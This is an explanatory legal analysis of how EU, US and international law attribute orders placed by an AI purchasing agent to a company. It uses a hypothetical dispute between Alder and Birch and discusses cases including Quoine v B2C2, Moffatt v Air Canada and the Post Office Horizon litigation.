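The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, gives each kind of electronic evidence its own legal effect. Only a human can create an electronic signature. A company creates an electronic seal, so Alder's agent would seal its tokens in Alder's name. The table includes the 2024 amendments, which added ledgers and archives.

| Qualified service | Legal effect |
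|---|---|
| Signature, by a person | The same effect as a handwritten signature |
| Seal, by a company | Presumption that the data are intact and their origin is correct |
| Timestamp | Presumption that the date and time are accurate and the data intact |
| Ledger | Presumption of the records' "unique and accurate sequential chronological ordering" and of their integrity |
| Registered delivery | Presumption that the data are intact, that the identified sender sent them and the identified addressee received them, and that the dates and times are accurate |
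| Archive | Presumption that the data are intact and their origin is correct while the provider preserves them |

Only qualified services have these effects, and their providers work under a national supervisor and undergo an audit at least every two years. A qualified seal also needs a certified device and a qualified certificate. If Alder's harness signs tokens with an ordinary key in a file, a court may not reject the signature merely because it is electronic or unqualified. But Birch gets no presumption and has to persuade the court in other ways.

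The presumption for qualified ledgers covers the sequence of the records, but not their origin or their date and time. A qualified ledger must establish where its records came from, but because the presumption doesn't cover origin, Birch still needs Alder's seal. If a revocation notice follows the order in the same ledger, the court presumes that the order came first. To get a presumption that the order existed on 3 November, Birch also needs a qualified timestamp. None of these presumptions covers the truth of what a token states.

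Implementing Regulation 2025/2531, which the software company iGrant.io summarises in *eIDAS*, set the detailed standards for ledgers in 2025. The regulation does not apply to services used only within a fixed group of companies under a contract, so a private ledger for Alder and its regular suppliers would probably carry no presumption.

The European Union also shifts the burden of proof onto qualified providers. If a qualified ledger operator breaks its duties by showing two histories and Birch loses money as a result, the operator has to prove that it acted neither intentionally nor negligently. If the operator is unqualified, Birch has to prove intention or negligence.

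### Attribution in the United States

American law has no equivalent list of presumptions. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. Birch may prove this "in any manner", for example by showing how well a security procedure identified the sender. A valid signature from a hardware module helps Birch persuade the court, but Birch still bears the burden of proof.

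The act also allows two companies' "electronic agents", software that trades by itself, to form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. So Alder cannot escape the order just by showing that its staff never saw it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but only if the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. That condition does not settle whether an order signed with a stolen key is attributable to the key's owner.

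### "The AI did it"

UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, treats an automated system as a tool with no will of its own. Alder and Birch can agree on how to attribute its actions. Without an agreement, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. In its guide, UNCITRAL lists facts that help identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. If Alder rents its agent from a hosting company, these facts would usually point to Alder. An unexpected result is not enough to avoid attribution.

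This kind of attribution links the system's output to a person instead of to the system. It does not establish whether the message came from Alder's system, so someone can still claim that a thief used the key.

Article 8 of the model law, which is optional for countries, covers surprising orders. Birch could not rely on the order if Alder could not reasonably have expected it and Birch knew, or should have known, that Alder did not expect it. If Alder had bought 40 units every month for three years, an order for 400 might have put Birch on notice. If Birch had planted the false stock figure itself, it would be hard to dispute that Birch knew. The article also covers interference by third parties, but an innocent Birch could still rely on an order that an outsider had corrupted unless Birch should have noticed something about it. UNCITRAL leaves the burden of proving any of this to national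 law.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs trade. A fault on Quoine's platform had allowed cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled them and argued that they rested on a mistake. For a program that always follows fixed rules, the majority looked at what its programmer knew and intended. They found that B2C2's programmer had not set out to exploit a mistake, and held Quoine liable for cancelling the trades. This test suits an AI agent badly, because nobody at Alder wrote a rule that would produce an order for 400 units.

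Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, and ordered it to pay about C$812.

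California has a similar statutory bar. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still contest causation and foreseeability, or argue that others share the fault. Alder therefore could not defend itself by saying that its agent had acted alone, but it could argue that Birch's false listing had caused the order.

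These rules assume that someone can trace the agent to a person. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new legal entity, the "A-corp", to make this possible. An A-corp would have publicly disclosed human owners but AI managers, and it could hold property, make contracts and be sued.

The owners would give an AI manager the A-corp's main key, and the manager would issue narrower credentials to other agents, as in Alder's delegation chain. After a dispute, an investigator could follow the credentials behind a signed action back to the A-corp and its owners.

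An A-corp could not argue that a sub-agent had exceeded its authority, because the law would not recognise the sub-agent as separate from the A-corp. This rule would remove one of Alder's denials. Read literally, however, it would also attribute to the A-corp whatever an outsider's AI did with a stolen credential, so the A-corp would bear the risk of theft, much as key-holders did in Utah.

Tracing the owners does not guarantee payment either. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so the owners would normally risk only what they had invested. If the A-corp that placed Birch's order owned $5,000, Birch would be $47,000 short. Courts could hold the owners personally liable for giving the A-corp too little money for its business, but Birch would have to bring that case as well.

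### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not require signatures, hash chains or ledgers, so a plain text file could satisfy Article 12 if it recorded the right events. Sharif's draft format goes beyond the Act's requirements.

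These duties probably wouldn't cover Alder's agent, because the high-risk categories include uses such as hiring and credit scoring but not ordinary purchasing. Even where the duties apply, keeping logs for six months may not be enough. If a dispute over a November order began in June, the company could lawfully have deleted its log.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Anyone who wants to rely on these logs should first check which date applies to the system.

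### When courts trusted the Post Office's computers

The British Post Office cases show what can happen when courts assume that a computer record is accurate. From 1999, branches used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office blamed the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

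Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then removed this requirement, and courts presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The sub-postmasters could not easily supply that evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults.

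The Post Office sued Lee Castleton over a shortfall of about £25,000. In 2007 the judge held that because Castleton had signed the branch's weekly accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. He lost, and the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*. It found that the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating the losses Horizon showed as certain. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions in 2024.

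A ledger might have exposed some of the remote changes, especially if Fujitsu's staff had needed their own keys to make them. But it would have preserved false shortfalls as well as real ones. So a court that presumes a token is unaltered should not also presume that it was accurate when Alder's harness wrote it. Whoever benefits from the presumption should have to disclose the system's known faults, since the other side may have no other way to learn of them.

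### Alder's order under two sets of rules

Suppose first that both companies are in the European Union and the token has a qualified seal and a qualified timestamp. Then suppose they are in an American state that has adopted the uniform act and the token has equally strong cryptography.

| Alder's denial | European Union | American state |
|---|---|---|
| "Someone stole our key" | The court presumes that the order came from Alder, which has to produce evidence of the theft | Birch has to prove that the order was Alder's act |
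| "Someone signed it later than it says" | The court presumes that the data existed at the time in the timestamp | Birch has to prove the date, and the timestamp is part of its evidence |
| "Someone misled the agent" | eIDAS leaves this to national contract law | The contract can stand although nobody at Alder saw the order, unless a rule such as mistake applies |
| "The agent had no authority" | National law on agency decides | State law on agency decides |

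In the last two rows, Birch's own conduct may matter more than the seal or the signature, neither of which settles the dispute. If Birch could read a $10,000 limit in the agent's credential, Birch would struggle to argue that it reasonably believed the agent could spend $52,000.

The two systems differ most when evidence is missing. Suppose Alder says that a thief used its key, and an ordinary disk failure has destroyed the signing log that would have settled the matter. Nothing else favours either account. In the European case, Alder has not rebutted the presumption, so the court treats the order as Alder's. In the American case, Birch has not met its burden, so the court does not hold Alder to the order, even though Birch's token is just as valid.
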